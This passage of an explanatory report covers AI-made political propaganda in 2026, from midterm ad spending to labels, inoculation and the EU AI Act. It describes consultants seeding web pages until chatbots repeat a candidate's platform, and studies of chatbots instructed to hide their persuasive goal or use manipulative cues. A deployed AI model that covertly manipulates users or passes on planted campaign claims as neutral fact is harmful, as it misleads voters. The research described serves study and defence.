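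Polls on the war could not show whether the Lego figures swayed Americans either, because Iran was also disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. That gave Americans economic reasons to turn against the war whether or not they had seen the figures.

### The president as a healer

In April 2026 Trump shared an AI-made picture on his platform, Truth Social, of himself in flowing robes, laying a glowing hand on a sick man. According to tportal, Nick Adams, a right-wing influencer and State Department envoy, had posted a version of it in February. Adams may have made the picture or only passed it on.

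The picture needed no caption because, as Harari observed, people around the world recognise the face of Jesus. That recognition also made it offensive to some people who might have been expected to like it. Christian activists and other conservatives criticised it, some calling it blasphemous and others seeing signs of a God complex. Trump took the picture down, which tportal says is rare for him, and a few days later shared another of himself beside Jesus.

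On 15 April Iran's embassy in Tajikistan posted an AI-made clip in which an angry Jesus attacks Trump. Iran's embassy in South Africa reposted the original picture with a caption suggesting that the sick man was Epstein. Within days, people had used the scene both to glorify the president and to ridicule him. An image generator can draw either version equally well, and viewers' beliefs affect whether they find a picture flattering or insulting.

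In these cases, the backlash comes closest to an observed change of judgement, but it is a poor measure because people who complain in public are not a random sample of Christians, and those who quietly liked the picture would not have made the news. In the Dutch deepfake experiment, researchers could compare Christians who had seen the joke about the crucifixion with Christians who had not. A survey with the same design could have shown whether the healer picture repelled more Christians than it inspired.

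Because Trump posted the picture publicly, offended supporters could see that other supporters were offended too. According to Chwe's account of common knowledge, this should have made it easier for them to object. Sending the same picture only to people likely to enjoy it would have carried less risk for a campaign, but those people would have had less reason to think that others admired it.

### Supporters who don't exist

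AI can also invent the people who display the symbols. *Fervent and fake*, an Agence France-Presse report in The Straits Times (2026), describes AI-made women in swimsuits or military uniform who praise Trump on TikTok and Instagram. One wears a red MAGA hat and asks other Trump voters to identify themselves in the comments. Another stands on a beach in front of an American flag. American media found hundreds of these accounts, some showing young men and some showing people in the uniform of immigration agents.

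It isn't clear who made them or whether anyone coordinated them. Daniel Schiff, who co-directs the Purdue lab, thinks many of the makers are using politics to make money. One account sent its followers to a shop selling MAGA-themed art for up to $500. Accounts hostile to Trump compete for the same attention. One of them shows him in grubby clothes riding a tricycle through rubbish.

The most popular account in the report, which featured a female soldier posing beside Trump, had almost a million followers before its suspension. But some of those followers may live outside the United States, be fake accounts themselves, or know that the soldier is artificial. An investor in AI companies wrote that she was amazed at how many men followed influencers who were "clearly AI".

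The main danger to judgement here is that people who think the women are real may overestimate how many young people in uniform support Trump. This has little to do with how stirring the flag is. A dishonest organiser could mislead Mrs Khan in the same way with twenty artificial neighbours. Followers who know the soldier is fake don't get this false impression from her, and may simply enjoy looking at her. A count of followers can't separate these two explanations, but researchers could compare them by asking followers what share of soldiers they think vote Republican.

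### Nationalist pictures in Slovakia and its neighbours

Brat za Brata ("Brother for Brother"), a pro-Russian motorcycle club in Slovakia, posts AI-made pictures on Facebook. They show blond young people in traditional costume, muscular medieval Slavs, and animals representing Russia, Slovakia and Czechia standing side by side. An essay on the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva contrasts these pictures with real photographs of the club, which show middle-aged men in black bomber jackets. The Russian flag appears in both sets of pictures.

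The club calls itself apolitical, but its leader has met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, and in March 2025 the club gave the Slovak president a petition against sanctions on Russia. Its pictures combine national symbols with the style of computer-animated family films. This fits Guilbeault and colleagues' point that AI systems tend towards the typical, since a medieval Slav drawn in that style could belong to many different countries.

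The essay offers a good explanation of why such pictures spread. Extremist symbols are illegal in some countries and banned on many platforms, but a cartoon bear with a flag is not. The philosopher Tomáš Koblížek adds that a movement can avoid hate-speech laws by dropping hints without ever telling the whole story. If someone objects, its members can say they were joking. Viewers who already know the story can fill in what the picture leaves out, as British readers can with the ration book.

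In one of the essay's harsher examples, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti posted pictures of red-eyed rats in a box marked "NATO". Jacopo Galimberti, who studies political images, compares the look of the AI-made pictures of migrants used by Germany's far-right AfD party with that of the drawings of Jews in the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The essay also claims that such posts can shift public opinion collectively even if no single one does, but it gives no audience figures or measurements of opinion to support this.

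Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, tried something similar on a much larger scale in the country's 2026 election. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, reports that Fidesz flooded social media with emotionally charged AI-made content after it could no longer buy political advertisements there. EDMO considers this the heaviest use of AI-driven disinformation in any EU country so far. Fidesz lost the election, though the content may have made its defeat smaller or larger.

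### Advertisements in the American midterms

The best counts come from the United States, where the Wesleyan Media Project tracks political advertising. Its researchers found AI-made or AI-enhanced advertisements by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for signs of AI in the advertisements they were already monitoring. They describe the method in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). Their running totals for the 2026 midterms were as follows:

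| Count | Advertisements | Estimated spending | Republican share of spending | Advertisements with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Published in May | 33 | about $20 million | not given here | not given here |
| Published on 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 83% | 31% |
| Advertisements up to 11 October | 220 | over $137 million | 88% | 27% |
| Published on 29 October | nearly 300 | $187 million | just over 90% | about a quarter |

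The third count appears in NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026), and IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) gives its closing date. Radcliffe (2026) reports the last count in *The SOJC AI Notebook*. The project's list of releases, *2026 Elections*, had no newer count three weeks after the vote on 3 November, so $187 million is the latest figure but not a final one.

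The project had identified less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 cycle. The increase is very large, even if some of it comes from people looking harder for AI. But the advertisements identified as using AI still made up less than 3 percent of all political advertising spending, which the project put at more than $7 billion for the cycle in *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

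The true amount must be higher, because nobody can reliably spot every use of AI and no federal law requires campaigns to disclose it. The project's method probably also overstates how often campaigns disclose AI use, because researchers can find labelled advertisements by searching for the label, but find unlabelled ones only if somebody notices that something looks wrong. The spending figures include everything spent on an advertisement, even if AI made only one scene in a 30-second spot.

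Many of these advertisements used famous stories. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), an NPR report, describes one from Mike Rogers, a Republican running for the Senate in Michigan. In it, his Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, hides in a Trojan horse with three other left-wing politicians in Greek armour. A banner on the horse reads "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM", and El-Sayed gloats that people think they are only Democrats.

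The myth gives viewers a way to interpret a candidate's moderate remarks. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 5 percent chance that some candidate is a communist, and believes that a communist would talk like a moderate only one time in five. If the candidate does talk like a moderate, Bayes' rule lowers her suspicion to about 1 percent:

(0.05 × 0.2)/(0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.01

If she accepts that communists come in disguise, she expects moderate talk from them every time, so hearing it from the candidate leaves her suspicion at 5 percent. The story alone can't raise her suspicion above that level, but it stops the candidate's own words from counting in his favour. This effect is more specific than general dislike, and it works even though the horse is plainly unreal.

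Another advertisement about El-Sayed looked real. It showed him laughing over a board game whose cards read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11", and it included a fabricated family photograph with four fully veiled women. Front Line Action, a committee aligned with the Republican senator Ted Cruz, produced the advertisement and labelled it as AI-made. NDTV reports that the committee spent over $92,000 on advertising against him. Viewers can see from the label that the scene is artificial, but the label doesn't dispute the suggestion that a Muslim candidate sympathises with terrorists.

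In Texas, Republicans made several fakes of the Democratic Senate candidate, James Talarico. The Straits Times' *AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms* describes one in which he writes "let there be six genders" in a Bible with a crayon. In another, he wears a dress and sings a parody of a song from *The Sound of Music*. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026), the group Citizens for Sanity paid a six-figure sum for the ad campaign that included the parody.

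His opponent, Ken Paxton, also remade the "Daisy" advertisement from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 campaign, with a girl in a hospital bed and Talarico as her doctor. Voters who remember the original may connect Talarico's views on transgender medicine with its threat of nuclear war. Others will see only a sick child and a doctor. We would need to know how many viewers recognised the allusion before crediting shared culture with any effect.

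### Lost elections and other poor measures

Many of the Republicans supported by AI-made advertisements lost. NHPR's headline about voters not being swayed is based mainly on these losses and on the opinions of political strategists. One strategist, the Democrat Basil Smikle, thought that the advertisements' absurdity may have weakened them and that true stories told by real people work better. His professional judgement is reasonable, but NHPR cites no comparison between voters who had seen the advertisements and similar voters who hadn't.

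Paxton's two races show why election results are a poor measure of whether AI fakes work. In the Republican primary, an advertisement supporting him used AI to show his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and Paxton won. In the general election, Paxton and his supporters made fakes of Talarico, and Paxton lost. The two electorates differed and both races had plenty of other advertising, so the fakes may not explain either result.

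Campaign spending is also a poor guide to the effect of AI-made advertisements. A Democratic campaigner told Fortune (2026) that his party's committees had put money into races because they were already competitive. If AI-made advertisements run mainly in close races, comparing those races with safe ones will confuse the advertisements' effect with the reasons for buying them. The president's party also tends to lose ground in midterm elections, which would have hurt Republicans whatever tools they used.

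Surveys about AI in elections measure what people believe or fear about its influence. *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reports a poll for Scripps News. The figure leaves out voters who never discovered they had been fooled, because they would answer no. Being fooled for a moment also needn't change anyone's vote. NHPR cites another survey in which 61 percent of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election, but this largely measures worry about other voters.

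New York University's Center on Technology Policy expects slopaganda to be better at mobilising supporters and raising money than at changing which candidate people prefer. This agrees with the petition experiments, where the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. It also suggests that donations are a better measure of slopaganda's effect than changes in candidate preference. Paxton's advertisement with the Bible carried a code that viewers could scan to donate, so his campaign could count the donations. To learn how many of them the fake had caused, the campaign would have needed to show a randomly chosen group of supporters an ordinary appeal with the same code.

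The advertisements might also backfire. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the New York centre, told Agence France-Presse that voters who dislike AI could think less of the candidate who used it. NDTV reports a survey in which 73 percent of respondents said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to generate pictures or video for an advertisement. Talarico seems to have seen an opportunity in this dislike of AI, since his own advertisements ended with the line "Made by humans, not A.I.", according to IBTimes UK.

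AI-made fakes may also lead people to doubt real evidence, a harm that counting swayed voters would not measure. The law professor Nathaniel Persily told Axios that he worries less about people believing fakes than about dishonest people dismissing real evidence as fake. If a genuine recording of a candidate appeared after months of AI-made fakes, some voters might ignore it. This is also a prediction, which researchers could test by showing people a real recording after different numbers of fakes.

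### What AI added to the propagandist's work

In 2024, people mostly used AI to illustrate stories that were already circulating. Trump and his running mate falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets, and AI-made pictures of people abusing animals then spread widely. Tuquero (2024), in *Not the AI election*, reports that the AI-made claims that got the most attention that year supported existing narratives. Paul Barrett, of New York University, told her that generative AI had not been needed to mislead voters. The cases from 2026 involve more AI and better pictures, but they still mostly use existing stories.

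AI helps campaigns most clearly by cutting costs. The advertising producer Fred Davis said that a scene which once cost $2 million to film could now cost $200,000 to generate, according to IBTimes UK, which relies on a column citing *The New York Times*. He was presumably thinking of unusually lavish scenes. Few Senate campaigns would have paid to film actors in armour riding through Michigan inside a wooden horse. AI may lead campaigns to use more myths simply because showing one no longer costs more than showing a man at a desk.

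Researchers have properly compared persuasiveness for only one of these uses, which involves text. Wack and colleagues found that DC Weekly, the Russian-linked site that more than doubled its output with GPT-3, also began to cover a wider range of subjects, while its articles stayed about as persuasive as before. The wider range might attract new readers, since someone uninterested in Ukraine may click on a story about crime.

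Making more of this material can also work against the people who produce it. Graeber and colleagues found that people forget a story faster if they have come across others like it. Ryan Leverenz, a programmer in Dallas, told NPR that he remembered thinking the AI-made advertisements were obviously fake, but couldn't recall what was in any of them. This is only one person's account, and his impression of a candidate could have changed even though he forgot the details. Still, an image of a politician in a superhero costume is probably harder to remember when people have already seen many like it.

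The Lego videos competed with many other online jokes about the war and gave American viewers nothing in particular to do. Griffith's The Birth of a Nation faced less competition, and the Klan had a recruiter ready outside the theatre. A picture that included the time and place of a demonstration would be closer to the historical cases, and researchers could at least count the people who came.

The campaigns of 2026 also put most of their visible AI spending into pictures and video, although the strongest measured effects of AI come from conversations. Radcliffe cites a Reuters report that a few candidates also paid consultants to influence what ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tell voters about them. One proposal, for the Massachusetts Republican Mike Minogue, was to publish hundreds of policy pages and citations on websites that chatbots often use, test the chatbots' answers, and keep changing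 the pages until the answers matched his platform. A voter who then asked a chatbot about him might mistake his campaign's claims for a neutral summary.

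## Labels, warnings and rules meant to limit the influence

A label saying that an answer comes from a chatbot wouldn't help the voter who mistakes a campaign's claims for a neutral summary. She already knows she is talking to a chatbot, but not that a candidate's consultants wrote the pages its answer is based on. Other protective measures can also fail because they address the wrong kind of influence. A label can correct a mistaken belief about where a message came from, and a warning can prompt people to think of objections, but neither does much if the message influences them in some other way.

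### Labels on arguments

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not name an author to the rest. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average.

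Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it, while only 31 percent of those who saw no label thought that the author was an AI system. But support rose by almost the same amount in both groups (a difference of 0.11 points, interval −1.73 to 1.96). It rose about 1 point more with the human label than with the AI label, which could easily be chance.

Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI author. But such judgements are a poor guide to whether people change their minds. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 3,861 people in which a label made a news article about a proposed policy seem less accurate but had limited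 effects beyond that.

Gallegos and colleagues told GPT-4o to rely on evidence and expert endorsement. They expect a label to reduce the persuasiveness of AI messages more when the messages sound personal and human. This fits the earlier finding that readers are less absorbed in a story if they think a machine wrote it. A label might therefore weaken the story of the Harris family more than the table of costs. Researchers could test this by putting the same label on both leaflets.

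### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared a label with a fuller disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults chatted with an AI system that argued for a policy with facts and evidence and had instructions not to reveal its goal. They chose 60 policies on which chatbots had been fairly persuasive in the 2025 British experiments. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but participants saw different notices:

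| Notice | Average change in support |
|---|---:|
| None | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label, before and during the chat | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, at least 98 percent said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot. The fuller notice did give people new information, and it cut the effect roughly in half. People who saw it also reported more counterarguing and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were hardly any angrier. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured these objections after people gave their final opinions, so the objections may not have caused the smaller shift.

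The notice revealed the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to hide the goal, all at once. That last detail would put most people on their guard, so a charity whose chatbot had nothing to hide might lose less by disclosing its purpose. The experiment also required everyone to exchange at least two rounds of messages. In ordinary life, some people would read the notice and leave, while others might see so many notices that they stopped reading them.

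All three groups talked with the same system, and its true facts were equally true in each, so the result does not show that half of the chatbot's original effect was manipulation. Some discounting is sensible, because an advocate who presents thirty facts has probably left out the unhelpful ones. But people may also have rejected sound arguments because they disliked being a target. The notice protects people from bad persuasion but also weakens some good persuasion.

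The chatbot in this experiment argued from evidence, so the result may not apply to one that uses shared stories. A similar notice for the home-care tax might tell people that the chatbot would mention wartime rationing to make the tax seem patriotic. British readers would then know what to look for, though some might still find the comparison moving.

### Labels on pictures

Suppose that a fake video of a politician lowers his rating by 6 points among viewers who believe it and by 2 points among viewers who know it is fake but still pick up an unpleasant association. If 60 percent believe it, the average loss is

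0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4 points.

A label that reduced the believers to 10 percent would cut the loss to 2.4 points. If a cartoon showed the same politician plotting with Satan, nobody would believe it, and the loss would be 2 points with or without a label. These figures are invented, and the effect of pure association may be much closer to zero, as it was for the photographed flags. But however large the effect is, a label can't remove it by telling viewers what they already know.

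Recognizing even a realistic fake doesn't remove all of its influence. The psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfakes of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants who were warned that the video was fake, and believed the warning, still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt. The videos were realistic and showed a stranger, so the study is only indirect evidence about political images.

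In 2024, the New York University centre directed by Scott Babwah Brennen tested AI labels on political advertisements, using wording from Florida and Michigan laws. The labels lowered people's opinion of the candidate who ran the advertisement, mainly when it attacked an opponent. This gives campaigns some reason to avoid AI, but it doesn't necessarily protect the opponent, because viewers may think less of both candidates.

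### Warnings given in advance

Inoculation is the best-studied kind of warning. It gives people a weakened form of a persuasive message, together with a rebuttal, so that they have objections ready when they meet the full version. The American psychologist William McGuire developed the method in the early 1960s, using what he called cultural truisms, such as the belief that everyone should brush their teeth after meals. He reasoned that people defend such beliefs badly because they have never heard anyone challenge them.

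In 2010 John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled the existing experiments on inoculation, which prepares people for a later persuasive message. Inoculated people resisted that message better than people who had received no preparation, by about 0.43 standard deviations. Many of the samples consisted of students, and the message usually came soon after the inoculation.

The largest recent tests target manipulative techniques in general. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues published experiments with short videos, each about a single technique. One covered emotionally loaded language, and another explained false choices with a scene from *Star Wars*, so shared stories can also help people resist persuasion. When the researchers ran videos as advertisements on YouTube, viewers tested within a day were about 5 percentage points better at identifying the technique. This test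 measured recognition, and people who can name a technique may still fall for it.

The effects fade at a rate that depends on the format. In 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues published five experiments with more than 11,000 people, in which texts and videos could still help after a month. The effect of a game faded faster, and reminders slowed the loss. Researchers also disagree about what the games teach. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed several experiments and concluded that players had become more suspicious of all news, true and false, without getting better at telling them apart. If people learned to distrust every sad story, they would reject the Harrises' story even if families like theirs were common.

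Some experiments come closer to testing resistance to stories. John Banas and Gregory Miller (2013) prepared people for *Loose Change*, a film that blames the American government for the attacks of 11 September 2001. Rebutting the film's factual claims beforehand protected people better than explaining its faulty logic. Kurt Braddock (2022) found that people who had been warned about extremist propaganda objected to it more and expressed less support for the group behind it. Both studies measured what people said soon afterwards, so they don't show whether inoculation prevents anyone from joining a movement.

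A warning can rebut a conspiracy film's claims in advance, but a flag beside a table of costs makes no claim to rebut. The warning would have to address the association instead, for example by asking readers whether they learn anything about carers from the flag. McGuire's reasoning suggests that this could be worth trying, because few British readers have heard anyone question whether the home front is a good model for tax policy, and so they have had little practice in objecting.

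### What the European Union prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act goes further and prohibits some AI manipulation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the wording. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices* that the ban applies only when all of its conditions are met.

Suppose a company in Dublin sells herbal drops through a chatbot. A customer mentions her arthritis and her parish. The chatbot reminds her of the woman in the Gospels who had spent all her money on doctors and was healed when she touched Jesus's cloak. It suggests that ordering the drops could be the customer's own act of faith.

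| Condition | The herbal drops |
|---|---|
| Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Met |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Not subliminal, since she can read every word. Arguably manipulative, because the story is no evidence about the drops. Deceptive if the chatbot falsely claims that they cure arthritis |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Possible if the story stops her asking whether the drops work; doubtful if the chatbot mentions it once and gives her accurate facts |
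| This causes a decision that the person would not otherwise have made | A trial with and without the story could show this for customers on average, but hardly for her alone |
| The result is significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Unlikely for a €30 bottle; much more likely if she gives up prescribed medicine |

The company would probably escape the ban if the only loss was €30, even if the chatbot had manipulated her. It would be at greater legal risk if the chatbot had encouraged her to abandon her treatment. It couldn't defend itself simply by showing that it never meant to distort her decision, because the law covers effects as well as aims. But its lawyers could still argue over the word "purposefully" if the model came up with the Gospel story by itself.

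According to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, providers of general-purpose chatbots must take proportionate steps to prevent foreseeable manipulation of this kind. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because of these fines, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly. It adds that other laws still apply, so the company might still break consumer law by making a false health claim, or data protection law by exploiting what it knows about her religion.

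The requirement of harm excludes most of the political material in this field too. If an AI-made flag picture shifts a million voters by a point, it is hard to say which of them has suffered significant harm. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) argue that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society. Like El-Sayed and colleagues, they count harm done by the process of manipulation itself. Legislators may reasonably hesitate to fine people for that kind of harm, since a court can establish an injury or a financial loss more easily than it can establish that someone's reasoning was bypassed.

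### Duties to disclose

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbot providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Companies that generate synthetic text, pictures or sound must mark it so that software can detect its origin. Garina (2026) reported in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that a reform then under discussion could give providers already on the market until 2 December to comply.

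Those who publish deepfakes must disclose them. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility. A lighter notice is enough for evidently satirical or artistic works. Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* explains that the deepfake rule covers content that resembles real people, places or events and would look authentic. Stylised or obviously artificial pictures are unlikely to count, so the rule would probably leave out the Lego figures and the cartoon bears with flags. This loss is smaller than it sounds because a label could do little against such pictures.

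A voluntary code accompanies these duties and supplies a common "AI" icon. In July 2025 the Commission published a separate code of practice for general-purpose AI. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that makers of the most powerful models should assess, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, either on a large scale or among people who make high-stakes decisions. This could be done with a national myth, but the definition doesn't single out stories or symbols.

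Rauchfleisch and Jungherr consider the EU's regulation on political advertising a better model for regulating chatbots. It requires advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they use personal data, to explain how they chose their audience. A similar rule for AI persuasion would require a campaign's chatbot to disclose its sponsor and its goal.

In the United States, disclosure depends mostly on state law. By the end of 2025, more than half of the states had laws on deceptive AI-made media in election campaigns. Most of these laws require a disclaimer, and a few, including those of Texas and Minnesota, prohibit some deepfakes shortly before an election. Many apply only to realistic fakes of candidates, but Michigan also requires a disclaimer on political advertisements made wholly or largely with AI. That requirement would cover even an obviously unreal image, such as a Trojan horse.

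### How AI companies test for manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework in September 2025. The April 2026 version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". To meet it, a model must do this over the course of interactions with people, in a way reasonably likely to add severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of such a model, reasoning that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

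One commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that Google still relies on its own judgement with limited outside accountability. The framework's wording covers only interactions with the model, so it would miss an AI-made film that spread among millions of viewers, however much the film changed their beliefs.

Google DeepMind's research is more detailed than its threshold. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. A third read one-sided information cards. Another third talked with a model that had a hidden goal, and the last third talked with one that was also instructed to use manipulative cues.

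On public policy, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained such a cue when it was given those instructions, compared with 8.8 percent when it was given only the goal. Both versions changed opinions more than the cards did, but the more manipulative version had no detectable advantage over the other. In the exploratory analysis, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less opinion change, and attacks on outsiders were associated with more. However, the model determined when each cue appeared, so appeals to guilt may have been more common when someone was already resisting.

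The eight cues came from the list by El-Sayed and colleagues, and none was a shared story, a symbol, or an appeal to religion or nation. Indian participants differed from British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, which is a good reason to test models in more than one country. This result doesn't show that cultural cues caused the differences, since the policies and the people who signed up also varied between countries. A better test would let the model use local stories with half the participants in each country but not with the other half.

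In its original 2023 framework, OpenAI treated persuasion as one of four major risks. Its tests included asking people to rate AI replies to posts from an online debating forum. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the framework. It said it would instead address the problem through its usage rules, which restricted political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations.

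In 2024, Anthropic measured how much people's opinions changed after they read arguments written by its models, and found its best model about as persuasive as human writers. The test did not vary a shared story or symbol while keeping the argument the same. In its safety policy that October, Anthropic wrote that researchers did not yet understand persuasion well enough for it to make commitments. Its 2025 usage rules prohibited deceptive political content and voter targeting.

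### Free speech and enforcement

A disclosure rule can suppress parody almost as effectively as a ban. In 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, published a parody of Kamala Harris's campaign advertising with an imitation of her voice. He then challenged a California law against deceptive election media. The law allowed labelled parody, but the required label would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. A federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down the following year.

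Some forms of disclosure are more modest. In *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that freed companies to spend money on elections, the Supreme Court also upheld a requirement to identify the sponsors of political advertisements. A rule that makes a campaign's chatbot name its sponsor and aim looks more like that requirement than like California's law, although courts might still object to making campaigns publish the chatbot's full instructions.

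A rule against all use of stories and symbols would be much harder to defend. Preachers, charities and both sides in most elections use them, and an official who had to decide which uses bypassed reason could easily rule against his opponents. Limiting the rule to AI-made material wouldn't help much, because a speaker can use an LLM to express a sincere belief. The Act's harm threshold avoids some of this danger by leaving ordinary political appeals alone, but this includes many that are manipulative.

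Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that, a year after the Act's first bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, and that responsibility for enforcement was split among many bodies. The lack of action may mean that the threat of large fines worked, that the authorities weren't ready, or that cases are hard to prove. The people who would need to complain may also not have noticed that they were influenced.

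Disclosure of purpose is also weak because it depends on what the campaign chooses to reveal, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare a chatbot's public notice with its instructions and a sample of its conversations, which is easier than working out what a human canvasser had in mind. That would work for a registered party or a company with offices in Europe. The makers of the Lego videos are in Iran and work anonymously, so an authority could act against them only through the platforms that show the videos.
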